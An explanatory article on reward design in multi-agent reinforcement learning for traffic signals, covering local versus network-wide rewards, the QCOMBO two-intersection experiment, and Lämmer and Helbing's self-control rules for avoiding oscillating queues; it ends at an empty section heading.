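# When locally rewarded controllers undermine network-wide goals in traffic signal learning

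## How traffic signals learn and what a local reward leaves out

Most traffic signals follow timing plans that engineers worked out in advance, or simple rules that respond to detectors in the road. For more than two decades researchers have also trained signals by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score after each one and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The most common design gives each signal its own learning program and its own score, computed from the traffic at that one intersection. The city's goal is usually to shorten trips across the whole road network, and a signal can raise its own score while those trips get slower.

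### Phases, queues and lost time

A movement is a path through an intersection from an incoming lane to an outgoing one, such as the left turn from the north. A phase is a set of movements that have green at the same time. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) counts eight pairs of movements that do not conflict at a typical four-way intersection where right turns may go at any time, so the signal has eight possible phases.

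Vehicles without green form a queue. Researchers draw the line between waiting and moving in different places (one threshold in use is a speed below 0.1 metres per second), but the bookkeeping is always the same. Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, write it as a balance from one decision to the next:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + arrivals(t) − departures(t)

Saturation flow, the rate at which a waiting queue discharges during green, caps departures. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Analysis Procedures Manual* (2025) defines it as the hourly flow that a group of lanes could carry if the light stayed green for the full hour. The National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) uses a base value of 1,750 passenger cars per hour per lane, or about one car every two seconds. Arrivals come largely from other signals, because the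 discharge of one intersection becomes the inflow of the next (Yazdani, Rezaali and Abdoos, *Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Each phase change wastes some time, which engineers call lost time. Drivers need a moment to get going when the light turns green, and a University of Idaho glossary notes that vehicles also stop in anticipation of the next phase. In the simplest form of Webster's classic formula, the shortest workable cycle is the total lost time divided by 1 − y, where y is the traffic in each phase's busiest lane as a share of saturation flow, added up over all phases. With two phases, 4 seconds lost in each and y = 0.8, the cycle must last at least 8 / 0.2 = 40 seconds. At y = 0.9 it must last at least 80. Queues grow without limit if the cycle is shorter than this, and drivers wait unnecessarily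 if it is longer. At a busy intersection, holding a green for longer is therefore often reasonable for the traffic at that intersection.

### Learning at one intersection

At each decision step the controller receives an observation, typically the queue on each lane and the current phase. It then takes an action. In many designs the action is the choice of the next phase; in others it is the length of the green, or simply whether to keep the current phase or move on. Traffic moves forward for a few seconds and the controller receives a reward, for instance minus the number of waiting vehicles. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

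return = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a queue ten steps in the future counts about a third as much as a queue now.

Many methods estimate the value of each action, which is the return expected after taking it in a given situation. After every step, the program compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves the estimate a little towards that sum. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Other methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. All of these methods need many trials, and Wei and colleagues point out that failed trials on a real street would cause traffic jams. Researchers therefore train in simulators. Recent work mostly uses SUMO, from the German Aerospace Center, and CityFlow, a simulator for city-wide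 networks.

### Many signals learning at once

The standard model for several learners in one environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Its state s describes the traffic on every road. Each of N signals receives its own observation, usually a small part of s, and chooses an action. These actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N), which determines the probabilities of the next state. Signal i receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a).

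Each controller's reward depends on the joint action of all the controllers. This is true even of a local reward, which is computed only from traffic at the controller's own intersection, because upstream signals affect when cars arrive there. An independent learner ignores this dependence, learning from its own reward and treating the other signals as part of the environment.

The network objective J is the quantity the city wants to maximise, such as the negative of the average travel time of all vehicles. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of the whole system as maximising the sum of all the signals' returns. However, each independent learner maximises only its own signal's return.

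### When a local reward is aligned

In a hypothetical example, signals A and B stand one after the other on a main road, and A extends its green by a few seconds. This saves drivers at A 5 vehicle-minutes (one vehicle-minute is one vehicle waiting for one minute). The extra cars reach B when it cannot let them through, and drivers there lose 8 vehicle-minutes, so the network is 3 vehicle-minutes worse off. If A's reward is minus the waiting time at A, the extension raises that reward by 5 because the delay at B isn't counted, and training makes the extension more frequent.

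A local reward is aligned if every change of action that raises it also raises the network objective. More exactly: hold the behaviour z of all other signals fixed and take any two courses of action x and y open to signal i. Then

if Rᵢ(x, z) > Rᵢ(y, z), then J(x, z) > J(y, z).

Both quantities must be long-run totals, since the harm at B comes after the gain at A. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) gives a slightly stricter condition, called "factored", in which the private score is at least as high if and only if the global score is. This rules out degenerate cases such as a reward that never changes, which passes the one-way test because it never rises but gives the controller nothing to learn from. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to today's teams of language models, requiring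 that an agent's score rank its actions in the same order as the team's reward when the teammates are fixed.

Local rewards can add up to the network objective and still favour actions that harm it. In the example, the rewards add up correctly (5 − 8 = −3), but A's reward favours the wrong action. Wolpert and colleagues demonstrated this failure with a puzzle about a crowded bar. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights, and a night is worth most to the group when six people come. One reward scheme split each night's value evenly among those who attended, so the private rewards summed exactly to the group's total. Each agent then did best by going on the emptiest night, so the crowd spread out to about 24 a night, which was too many for any night to be good. In a typical week late in training, the group scored about 3.25, while a near-optimal arrangement scored 13.05.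 That arrangement put 132 agents on one night and six on each of the others, but under the even split no agent would choose to be on the crowded night. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer make the same point with rush-hour drivers, who each try to get home quickly and together clog the freeway.

An aligned change at A may still worsen traffic at B, even badly, provided that the network as a whole gains. Alignment only covers changes by one signal at a time, so a network of perfectly aligned signals can settle on timings that no single change would improve but a joint change would. For example, if two signals' greens are badly timed relative to each other, both might have to shift before either shift improves the network's performance.

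Misalignment is also a matter of degree. If the extension had delayed B's drivers by 2 vehicle-minutes instead of 8, the network would have gained 3 and A's local reward would have favored the right choice. A local reward harms the network only when the side effects outweigh the local gain, and that varies with the road layout and the hour of the day.

### Why designers use local rewards anyway

The habit of tuning one intersection without considering its neighbors is older than machine learning. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) observes in its signal timing manual that engineers who fine-tune a problem intersection do not usually consider the effect on nearby intersections. Learned controllers neglect these effects for more specific reasons.

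The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of signals. If each signal has |A| actions, N signals have |A|^N joint actions. With eight phases each, two signals have 64 joint actions and sixteen have about 280 trillion. For the largest network on which Zhang and colleagues tested their method, with 196 intersections, the count has 178 digits. A central controller could never finish learning a separate value for each joint action, and Yazdani and colleagues add that collecting all the data in one place causes delays and requires heavy communication.

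This argument supports splitting up the control but not the reward, because separate controllers could all receive the same network score, which would be aligned with the network's goal by definition.

A shared score doesn't show how much each signal contributed to it. If A makes a good choice while a dozen other signals make bad ones, the score falls, and A's controller learns that its good choice was a mistake. This noise averages out over enough trials, but the number of trials can be very large. In the bar experiment, agents that all received the group's total eventually reached the best outcome, but they needed 1,250 weeks in one variant and 6,500 in another. That was about 5 times and more than 30 times as long as agents given a difference reward, which subtracts out what the others did. The experiment was a toy problem with a simple learning rule, but Deshmukh and colleagues also find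 that when a team shares a single reward, the noise in each agent's learning signal grows in proportion to the size of the team. In their test with 16 agents, estimating each agent's own contribution cut the error in that signal by a factor of 30. Their agents act in a fixed order and traffic signals do not, but the arithmetic of the noise is much the same.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer define learnability as how strongly an agent's score responds to its own actions compared with other agents' actions. They show that in general no score is both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned with the network's goal. A local reward is near the learnable end of this trade-off, and the shared network score is at the aligned end. Most proposed remedies for traffic signals are attempts to strike a better balance between the two.

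Travel time is also hard to use as a reward in practice, because a controller cannot observe it until the vehicle's trip ends. By then, as Wei and colleagues explain, several signals have acted on that vehicle many times. Designers use queue length instead because it is available within seconds of an action, although short queues do not always mean short trips.

### Three causes of a poor network result

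The local reward is an obvious possible cause when a network of learned signals performs badly, but two other faults produce much the same traffic jams, and papers often confuse these causes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, attribute "myopic and self-interested behaviors" to each signal observing only part of the network. Limited observation can make a controller short-sighted, but self-interest comes from the reward.

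The fault in the example of A and B is a misaligned reward, which more information would not fix. A controller at A with a perfect view of B's queue would still extend the green, because the extension still earns +5. Researchers can identify this fault by giving one controller full information, keeping all the others fixed, and checking whether the action it then chooses is bad for the network.

A controller with the right reward can still do harm if it lacks information. Suppose that A's controller receives the network's total as its reward, but its detectors cover only its own approaches. Half of the time, B has room and the extension saves 5 vehicle-minutes without adding delay elsewhere. The other half of the time, as in the case above, the extension causes a net loss of 3. A's detectors give the same readings in both cases. Extending every time gains 1 vehicle-minute on average and never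 extending gains nothing, so the best available policy is to extend every time, even though this does harm in half of the cases. A detector on B's road would let the controller extend only when B has room, raising the average gain to 2.5 without changing the reward.

Unstable learning is harder to spot because it may leave no trace in any single controller. The value of extending a green at A depends on how B handles the cars. While B's controller still favours the main road, the extension is harmless and A's controller learns to use it. When B's controller then learns to give more green to its side street, A's estimates are out of date. A adjusts, which changes the arrivals at B, and B adjusts in turn. Wei and colleagues report that independent learners without communication usually fail to settle on fixed policies in complicated networks. On simple main roads they have done well and even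 formed small green waves, in which a group of cars meets one green after another. Learning can be unstable even with aligned rewards and good sensors. A fair test is to freeze the other signals' policies while one controller trains. If learning then settles on something good for the network, the problem was that the other policies kept changing.

The faults also need different fixes: a different reward for the first, sensors or messages between signals for the second, and a different training method for the third. Experiments seldom test these fixes separately. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that add data from neighbouring signals to both a controller's observations and its reward. When traffic improves under such a method, we cannot tell from the improvement alone which change was responsible.

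## Two signals on one road, where one learned controller overloads the other

In *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019) tested their training method, QCOMBO, on a SUMO simulation of two intersections, the smallest network in which one learned signal can harm another. A two-way main road with 700 vehicles an hour crosses a nearly empty street with 10 an hour at signal A and, 400 metres further on, a busy street with about 600 an hour at signal B (600 in the text, 620 in the table of flows). Every vehicle drives straight on. Each signal gives green either to the main road or to its cross street, and its controller repeatedly chooses whether to keep the current phase or switch.

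### Why A holds the main road green

Under its local reward, A's controller gains 1 point in each five-second interval for every vehicle that passes and loses 1 for every phase change. It also loses half a point for each unit of queue length, waiting time or delay, and a quarter of a point for each vehicle that brakes sharply.

A car reaches A about every 5 seconds on the main road and about every 6 minutes on the quiet street. If the controller gives the quiet street a green light for 10 seconds when nobody is there, it loses 2 points for switching there and back and stops about two main-road cars. When a car arrives on the quiet street, the growing penalty for its wait soon makes a short green worthwhile. The best local policy is therefore to give the quiet street a green for a few seconds about ten times an hour and keep the main road green otherwise.

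Under this policy, main-road cars reach B in a stream with hardly any gaps, and B must interrupt the stream to serve its own cross street. The authors argue that A should turn the main road's light red from time to time to relieve B. Zhang (2019), in a master's thesis with the same title, adds that A would get a "lower individual reward" for the good of the system.

Closing the main road at A only changes when cars reach B, which still has to serve all of them. Cars leave A in groups, and B can serve its cross street in the gaps between them.

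B also has enough capacity for all of this traffic. At a saturation flow of 1,750 cars an hour per lane, the two phases at B need green for 700/1,750 + 620/1,750 = 0.75 of the time, even if each flow uses a single lane. With 8 seconds lost per cycle, a cycle of about 33 seconds is long enough. The simulated cars accelerate slowly, so the actual discharge rate may be lower, but QCOMBO kept the queues in this network close to zero. A can make B harder to control, but a long queue builds up at B only if B's controller also runs its own intersection badly, which B's local reward penalises.

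### What the learned controllers did

Zhang, Yang and Zha compared QCOMBO with five other learning methods. Independent Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the signal's local reward. Independent actor-critic uses the same reward but adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. The other three methods learn from a global reward, a weighted sum of all the local ones:

- VDN treats the value of a joint action as the sum of the signals' separate values and trains that sum on the global reward.
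- QMIX replaces the sum with a learned formula in which the joint value never falls when one signal's value rises.
- COMA scores a signal's action against the average of the alternatives open to it, with the other signals' actions held fixed.

The phase choices at A partly match the argument about selfishness. Independent Q-learning kept the main road green for long stretches, but independent actor-critic, which had the same local reward, split its time almost equally between the two phases. QCOMBO and COMA favoured the main road but occasionally gave it a red light. VDN gave the quiet street more green than it needed, and QMIX chose it more often than the main road.

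The table gives the final queue lengths in stopped vehicles. Each is the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is for a second network, a two-by-two grid of intersections with 700 vehicles an hour on each of its four roads.

| Method | Reward | Two signals in a row | Two-by-two grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | local | 29.78 (22.97) | 23.92 (24.98) |
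| Independent actor-critic | local | 34.37 (33.20) | 41.89 (1.71) |
| VDN | global | 10.29 (15.08) | 38.12 (29.13) |
| QMIX | global | 16.91 (19.11) | 25.10 (32.10) |
| COMA | global | 7.72 (8.53) | 2.10 (0.30) |
| QCOMBO | both | 1.12 (0.96) | 1.80 (0.05) |
| Random switching | none | 25.15 (7.77) | 26.57 (0.00) |
| Fixed switching every 30 seconds | none | 27.59 (4.51) | 36.14 (0.00) |

On the two-signal road, independent Q-learning did no better than random switching. It may not have done worse either, because with five runs and a standard deviation of 23, its mean is uncertain by about 10 vehicles. The gap between independent Q-learning and QCOMBO is nearly three times that uncertainty, so it is probably real.

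With spreads this large, the averages also describe few of the runs. For instance, four runs with a queue of 3.5 and one with a queue of 37 would produce about the same result as VDN's 10.29 with a spread of 15.08. A method that usually works but occasionally fails badly has a different problem from one that always settles on a mediocre policy.

Fixed switching is a weak benchmark because it gives the street with ten cars an hour as much green as the main road, which no engineer would do at A. Random and fixed switching don't optimize a local reward, yet their queues of 25 to 28 vehicles are about as long as those of independent Q-learning, so bad timing alone can produce queues of that length.

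The ranking also depends on the measure. On vehicle delay, computed from average speeds, independent Q-learning scored 2.37 on the two-signal road. That was better than random switching (2.81), QMIX (2.82) and VDN (2.91), and not far behind QCOMBO (2.08).

### How QCOMBO ties local values to a global one

QCOMBO trains two kinds of value estimate together. Each signal i has a local estimate, Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ), which depends only on its own observation and action. A network-wide estimate, Q(s, a), depends on the full state and every signal's action. Training minimises the sum of three losses.

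The individual loss is the squared error of ordinary independent Q-learning, averaged over the signals.

The global loss does the same for Q(s, a) with the global reward Σᵢ kᵢRᵢ. The weights kᵢ come from PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, and are higher for well-connected intersections. To value the next step, the program assumes that each signal will take the action with the highest local estimate, so it doesn't have to search all the joint actions.

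The consistency loss connects the two:

L_cons = E[ ½ ( Q(s, a) − Σᵢ kᵢ Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) )² ]

A factor λ weights this third loss. When λ = 0, the global estimate does not affect any signal's choices, and the method reduces to independent Q-learning.

This term discourages selfishness because B's local estimate leaves out the effect of A's choice. When A decides whether to extend its green, the extra cars have not reached B yet, so B's estimate is the same either way. The global estimate does differ between the two choices, and only A's estimate can adjust to match it. Making the local rewards add up to the global one would not be enough by itself, since those rewards can still favour harmful actions.

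The size of the effect can be worked out for the hypothetical extension that saves 5 vehicle-minutes at A and costs 8 at B. Treat it as a single decision with perfectly accurate learning, and give the two signals weights of ½ each, as PageRank does for two intersections linked only to each other. Minimising the three losses together then gives A's learned advantage for extending:

(5 + 3.5λ) / (1 + 1.5λ)

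This is 5 at λ = 0 and falls towards 2.3 as λ grows, but never becomes negative. With these weights, the incentive reverses only if the network's net loss is more than twice A's gain. The term weakens the incentive by an amount that depends on λ, the weights and the size of the harm, so Zhang, Yang and Zha overstate its effect when they write that it prevents any signal from doing well at the network's expense.

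The authors also say the term stabilises the learning of the local estimates by keeping them close to the global one. QCOMBO's short queues could come from either effect.

### Selfishness or poor learning

If selfishness were the main cause, local rewards should do most harm where a signal can improve its own reward by making its neighbour's traffic worse. A signal in the two-by-two grid has little chance to do this. Every road is equally busy, so a signal that holds one direction green soon has a long queue of its own in the other. QCOMBO's queue of 1.80 shows that all four intersections can be nearly clear at once, which would also give each signal a very good local reward.

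Independent Q-learning still ended with a queue of about 24 vehicles on this grid. Vehicles waited 77 times as long as under random switching, although the reward penalises waiting, so the controllers failed at their own objective. Zhang concludes that signals must learn cooperation from the global reward "even in this symmetric setting", but a simpler explanation is that the controllers had not learned to run their own intersections.

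The actor-critic results on the two-signal road fit this explanation. Actor-critic used the same local reward as independent Q-learning, but it divided the green equally and had an even longer queue. A controller that had learned to maximize its local reward would not give half of its green to ten cars an hour.

VDN and QMIX, which learn from a global reward, also had long queues on the grid, and VDN's were longer than those of either random or fixed switching. Neither method can gain by sending a queue to a neighbour, because the neighbour's losses count in the shared reward. The paper suggests that VDN's sum of separate values is too simple and that QMIX's more complicated formula is hard to train, which would be problems with learning rather than incentives.

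All the methods had little experience to learn from. Each run lasted 12,000 time steps, which left about 1,100 training decisions per signal after the start-up period and the pauses for evaluation. The paper's appendix gives a step as 0.1 seconds, which would make the run 20 minutes long, with three or four cars on the quiet street. Other parts of the description imply one-second steps and a run of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

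The controllers also explored heavily, starting with 90% random actions and multiplying that share by 0.995 after each training cycle. If a cycle was one 400-step training period, as the description suggests, about 84% of actions were still random at the end. A's controller would then have learned alongside a B that switched almost at random, and faced a quite different B in the evaluation. The schedule alone cannot explain the failures, because QCOMBO coped with it. But it would have put methods that need more data at a disadvantage.

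COMA differs from independent actor-critic in several ways at once: its reward is global, its value estimate uses the full state, and it compares each action with counterfactual alternatives. Its success therefore doesn't show which difference is responsible. Likewise, QCOMBO's consistency term adds the global reward and information about the whole network together.

My best reading of the evidence would put most of the 30-vehicle queue down to poor learning.

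The long greens at A are what a selfish controller would choose, but the paper gives only one queue figure for the whole network, so it is unclear whether the cars were waiting at B.

### A comparison that separates the causes

The easiest check is to report each signal's own reward and queue. If A scores well while B does badly, A's local reward is a plausible cause, whereas two bad scores suggest poor learning. A stronger test would rerun independent Q-learning on the two-signal road, changing only the reward from local to global. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a convenient way to vary the reward, using a weight α that makes it purely local at 0 and fully global at 1. Training A next to a fixed, competent B would then show how much of the remaining problem comes from two controllers learning at once.

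With only two signals, the global reward should not be too noisy to learn from. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared team and individual rewards in the arcade game Space Invaders, and independent learners did no worse with the team reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites similar evidence from the strategy game StarCraft, where simple independent learners with a team reward matched more elaborate methods like COMA and QMIX. The poor results of VDN and QMIX on traffic are therefore weak evidence against global rewards as such.

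Zhao and Li (2026) ran the comparison on other problems in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*. They kept the learning method fixed and changed only whose rewards counted towards each agent's score. In one game, 20 agents stand in a ring, and each can take an action that benefits itself but harms the next two agents. Agents that learned from only their own rewards ended with a team total of −159. When their immediate neighbours' rewards counted too, the total was +158. The results varied by less than 0.4 across five runs, so the agents with local rewards had reliably learned harmful behaviour. This is much clearer evidence of selfishness than an average queue of 30 with a spread of 23.

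The same authors then trained 196 signals on a simulated Manhattan grid, with three runs per reward:

| Rewards that count for each signal | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 6.77 | 298 |
| Its own and its neighbours' | 6.68 | 276 |
| All within two intersections | 6.50 | 259 |
| All 196 signals' | 15.62 | 969 |

On this grid, extending the local reward to include signals up to two intersections away shortened the average queue by only 4%. The global reward more than doubled the average queue, because noise from the 195 other signals obscured the effect of any one signal's action. Zhao and Li conclude that most of the effects of a signal's actions here fall at its own intersection.

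Their test may understate the harm from local rewards, because each signal's "own" reward included a penalty for the difference between inflow and outflow. If outflow counts the vehicles on outgoing roads, as such measures usually do, that reward already included some information about downstream conditions. Results for *VLALight* (2026), a controller built on a vision-language model, are less favourable to local rewards. On two New York networks, also with 196 intersections, its signals learned from both local and network-level rewards, and removing the network-level part worsened every traffic measure.

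The two results are compatible because *VLALight* adds a network reward to the local one instead of replacing it. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao and Gong (2020) found the same pattern in computer networks, where routers must also avoid sending traffic into a neighbour's queue. Purely local and purely global rewards both tended to produce poor policies, and mixtures of the two did better.

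## Two intersections that are stable apart and unstable together

In an older example from queueing theory, two intersections follow a fixed rule that works well at either one alone. Once traffic runs between them in both directions, their queues grow without limit. Poor training cannot explain this failure, because the example involves no learning.

The example comes from factory scheduling. In *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, Kumar and Seidman (1990) studied machines that each handle several types of part and follow their own rules for what to process next. They found that under some of these rules, the stock of waiting parts can grow forever if parts travel in loops between machines, even when switching between types takes no time. Lämmer and Helbing (2008) adapted the example to traffic signals in *Self-Control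 of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*. Lämmer (2010) worked through a simplified version with formulas in *Stabilitätsprobleme voll-verkehrsabhängiger Lichtsignalsteuerungen* ("Stability problems of fully traffic-responsive signal control").

### The clearing rule at one intersection

A clearing rule keeps a street green until its queue is gone and then switches to another street. Take two streets with inflows q₁ and q₂ and saturation flows S₁ and S₂, and suppose that switching takes no time. One full round of greens multiplies the queue by

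q₁q₂ / ((S₁ − q₁)(S₂ − q₂))

The queue shrinks when this factor is below 1, which happens exactly when q₁/S₁ + q₂/S₂ < 1. A fixed timing plan can handle the traffic under the same condition, so the clearing rule wastes no capacity. According to Lämmer, the rule also minimises waiting at such an intersection.

### One full oscillation

In Lämmer's network, eastbound cars enter on two lanes at the western intersection, drive straight through, and turn left from a single lane at the eastern intersection. Westbound cars do the same in the opposite direction, entering at the eastern intersection and turning left at the western one. At each intersection, the paths of the entering and turning cars cross, so only one stream can have a green light at a time.

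Each stream brings 20 cars a minute, and a lane discharges 33.3 cars a minute. The load on each intersection is therefore 20/66.7 + 20/33.3 = 0.9. At an isolated intersection, the clearing rule would cut the queue to 64% of its length each round.

The table shows how the queues change after 10 eastbound cars have gathered at the western intersection. (Lämmer's caption gives 30, but the times in his figure match 10.) Lämmer leaves out switching losses and the travel time between the intersections, and treats traffic as a fluid, so the table includes fractions of cars.

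| Time (seconds) | West, entering | West, turning | East, entering | East, turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 112.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first 13 seconds, the western intersection clears its queue through two lanes. These cars arrive at the eastern intersection twice as fast as its single turning lane can take them, so a queue forms. The eastern signal gives this queue a green light, which holds back the westbound cars.

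The western signal wastes green time from 13 to 45 seconds. The western queue has cleared, but the signal stays green for eastbound cars because no westbound cars are reaching its turning lane. Eastbound cars now arrive at 20 a minute on a road that could discharge 67. They keep joining the turning queue in the east, so that queue takes 32 seconds to clear. By then, 15 westbound cars are waiting to enter.

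The same thing then happens in the other direction, starting from 15 cars. Each half of the oscillation multiplies the queue by q/(S − q) = 20/13.3 = 1.5, where S is the saturation flow of one lane. After a full oscillation, the queue where the first 10 cars waited has grown to 22.5.

Lämmer and Helbing's simulation has 1,100 cars an hour arriving from each side and loses 5 seconds at each switch. Their figure shows the same pattern. Streets that are already clear get green from 20 to 45 seconds and again from 70 to 130, while the other streets are, in Kumar and Seidman's phrase, "being starved of input".

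### Enough capacity on average

A fixed plan can serve this network if the load on each intersection is below 1:

q₁/2S + q₂/S < 1 and q₁/S + q₂/2S < 1

The clearing rule has a stricter requirement, q₁/S + q₂/S < 1. With equal inflows, a fixed plan can handle up to 22 cars a minute from each side, while the clearing rule can handle only inflows below 17. The interaction therefore reduces capacity by a quarter.

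Wasted green accounts for the missing capacity. In every 112.5 seconds, the western intersection spends 32 seconds using only 30% of what its green could discharge. This is equivalent to losing 22.5 seconds of green, or 20% of the time, which leaves 80% for traffic that needs 90%. The eastern intersection loses the same share half an oscillation later.

Lämmer and Helbing name two conditions under which this instability has appeared, a clearing rule and a network that contains cycles. In an acyclic network, the intersections can be ranked so that all traffic moves from lower to higher ranks. Real road networks are never acyclic, because drivers can always get from one intersection to another and back. Lämmer and Helbing complain that many researchers had tested decentralised signals only at single intersections or on one-way streets, where the feedback is missing.

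The failure occurs without any road filling up, because the model assumes that a green light always lets cars out at the saturation flow, however long the queue ahead. In a real city the growing queues would eventually cause spillback, but that spillback would be a result of the instability. Lämmer and Helbing blur this point in their conclusions, where they credit their remedy's success to avoiding spillback, which their model excludes. An earlier model by Helbing, Lämmer and Lebacque, in *Self-Organized Control of Irregular or Perturbed Network Traffic*, did let roads fill up.

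Better training would not help either, because a controller perfectly trained at a single intersection of this kind would learn the clearing rule, and two such controllers would set off the oscillation as soon as they shared a road. Stopping eastbound cars at the western intersection at 13 seconds would help, because the eastern turning lane would then clear in another 13 seconds instead of 32. But a reward based on local waiting time penalises showing red to moving traffic when nobody is waiting on the other street.

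Unlike the hypothetical signal that gains 5 vehicle-minutes at its neighbour's expense, neither intersection benefits in the long run. Both queues grow for ever, so a local reward summed over a long enough period would reflect the harm. But with a decision every five seconds and a discount factor of 0.9, a queue that comes back after 112 seconds counts less than a tenth as much as a queue now. Each half-oscillation also lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, so later queues are discounted even more. Predicting that far ahead is also difficult. Lämmer and Helbing put the useful limit at about twice the driving time between two intersections, or 30 to 40 seconds on a typical street, because beyond that a signal's forecast depends on how its neighbour responds to the signal's own next decisions.

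### A rule for waiting time and a rule for neglected streets

Lämmer and Helbing's remedy keeps control local and combines two rules. The first, the optimising rule, is meant to minimise the waiting time of the cars that the current decision affects. For each street i, the controller predicts the number of cars nᵢ that its next green could clear, including cars still on their way, and the green time gᵢ needed to clear them. The time still needed before the street can get green is τᵢ.

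Suppose street 1 has green and street 2 is waiting. Finishing street 1 first costs street 2's cars (τ₁ + g₁)·n₂ in waiting time. Switching at once costs street 1's cars (τ₂ + g₂)·n₁, plus an extra delay D₁ because the signal must later switch back. Finishing is better if

(τ₁ + g₁)·n₂ < D₁ + (τ₂ + g₂)·n₁

Dividing both sides by n₁n₂ and rearranging gives each street a priority,

πᵢ = nᵢ / (pᵢ + τᵢ + gᵢ)

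and the street with the highest priority gets green. The penalty pᵢ is zero for the street that already has green; for any other street it is the extra delay per car that interrupting the current green would cause. The priority is roughly the number of cars served per second. It jumps when a platoon comes within range, so the signal can turn green just in time and a green wave can form without any central plan.

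On its own, this rule can neglect a side street forever. Lämmer gives the example of a three-lane main road at 80% of its saturation flow and a one-lane side street at 10%, again without switching losses. A 100-second cycle could serve both, with 80 seconds of green for the main road and 10 for the side street. But the main road's priority is 1.33 cars a second, and the side street's can't exceed 0.56, the most one lane can discharge, so the side street never gets green however long its queue becomes.

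A planner that compares whole signal sequences over the next 60 seconds makes the same mistake. With five cars waiting on the side street, serving them now causes 428 vehicle-seconds of delay within the planning period, while leaving them until the end causes 400. With six cars, the figures are 580 and 460. Waiting looks even better with the longer queue because clearing it would hold up the main road for longer.

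The stabilising rule sets limits to this neglect. It uses two chosen periods: T, the interval within which each street should get green on average, and a longer Tmax, which no street's interval may exceed. A street becomes critical when the number of cars that its next green could clear reaches

cᵢ(z) = qᵢT·(Tmax − z) / (Tmax − T)

Here qᵢ is the street's average inflow, and z is the time from the end of its last green to when its queue could next be clear. At z = T, the threshold equals the number of cars that arrive in an average period T. It then falls to zero as z reaches Tmax, so that even an empty street gets a green. With an inflow of 20 cars a minute, T = 90 seconds and Tmax = 120 seconds, the threshold is 30 cars at 90 seconds and 15 at 105.

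Critical streets join a list and get green in the order in which they joined. A street leaves the list when its queue is gone or when it has used up its maximum green:

Gᵢ = (qᵢ/Sᵢ)·T + (Sᵢ/ΣS)·R

The first term is the green time the street needs for its average traffic. The second is its share of the spare time R, the part of T left after all streets' needs and all switching losses. If the list is empty, the optimising rule determines which street gets green; otherwise the first street on the list does.

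T is long enough to serve every street if it is at least the shortest workable cycle from Webster's formula. The paper concludes that its controller should keep queues bounded whenever a fixed plan with cycle T would. The argument assumes that cars can always move on green and that the controller knows each street's average inflow. The controller needs no data on the neighbour's queues and no network-wide reward.

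### Each rule alone and both together

Lämmer and Helbing first simulated a single intersection with two busy two-lane streets and two quiet one-lane streets, only one of which could have green at a time. They compared their rules with a fixed 120-second cycle:

- The optimising rule alone beat the fixed cycle in light traffic, but its queues grew without limit above a load of about 0.6. It gave the side streets green too seldom or too briefly. Lämmer later reported a similar simulation from his doctoral thesis in which the limit was about 0.75.
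- The stabilising rule alone kept the queues bounded at every load, but they were always longer than under the fixed cycle.
- With both rules together, queues were shorter than under the fixed cycle at every load.

The fixed cycle makes the combined rule look better than it should in light traffic. At a load of 0.3, with 5 seconds lost at each of four switches, a 29-second cycle would have been long enough, and many drivers in the comparison therefore waited longer than necessary at red. This doesn't affect the main result, that the optimising rule on its own fails at loads where the combined rule works.

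The two-intersection network is a harder test. With the lanes of Lämmer's version, the 1,100 cars an hour put a load of 0.917 on each intersection, so the lower limit for T is 10/(1 − 0.917) = 120 seconds. T was set to exactly this limit, which left no spare time, but the queues still settled into a repeating pattern and every stream got green once in 120 seconds. The stabilising rule broke the oscillation by ending the green for turning cars once too many cars were waiting to enter. The entering cars then reached the other intersection while it still had time to serve them.

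Another simulation used a nine-by-nine grid with irregular roads. The combined rule gave much shorter queues than a fixed 90-second cycle until total inflow reached 18,700 cars an hour, when the first intersections were overloaded and no control method could have kept up. The fixed plan had no green waves because its cycles started at random times relative to neighbouring signals. A later study by Helbing and Lämmer used a stronger baseline, an adaptive controller with green waves, tuned in the same simulation of central Dresden. The supervised local signals still reduced both the average travel time and its variation. The Santa Fe Institute reported that delays fell by 10 to 30 percent in the two researchers' simulations.

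### Later results on local rules

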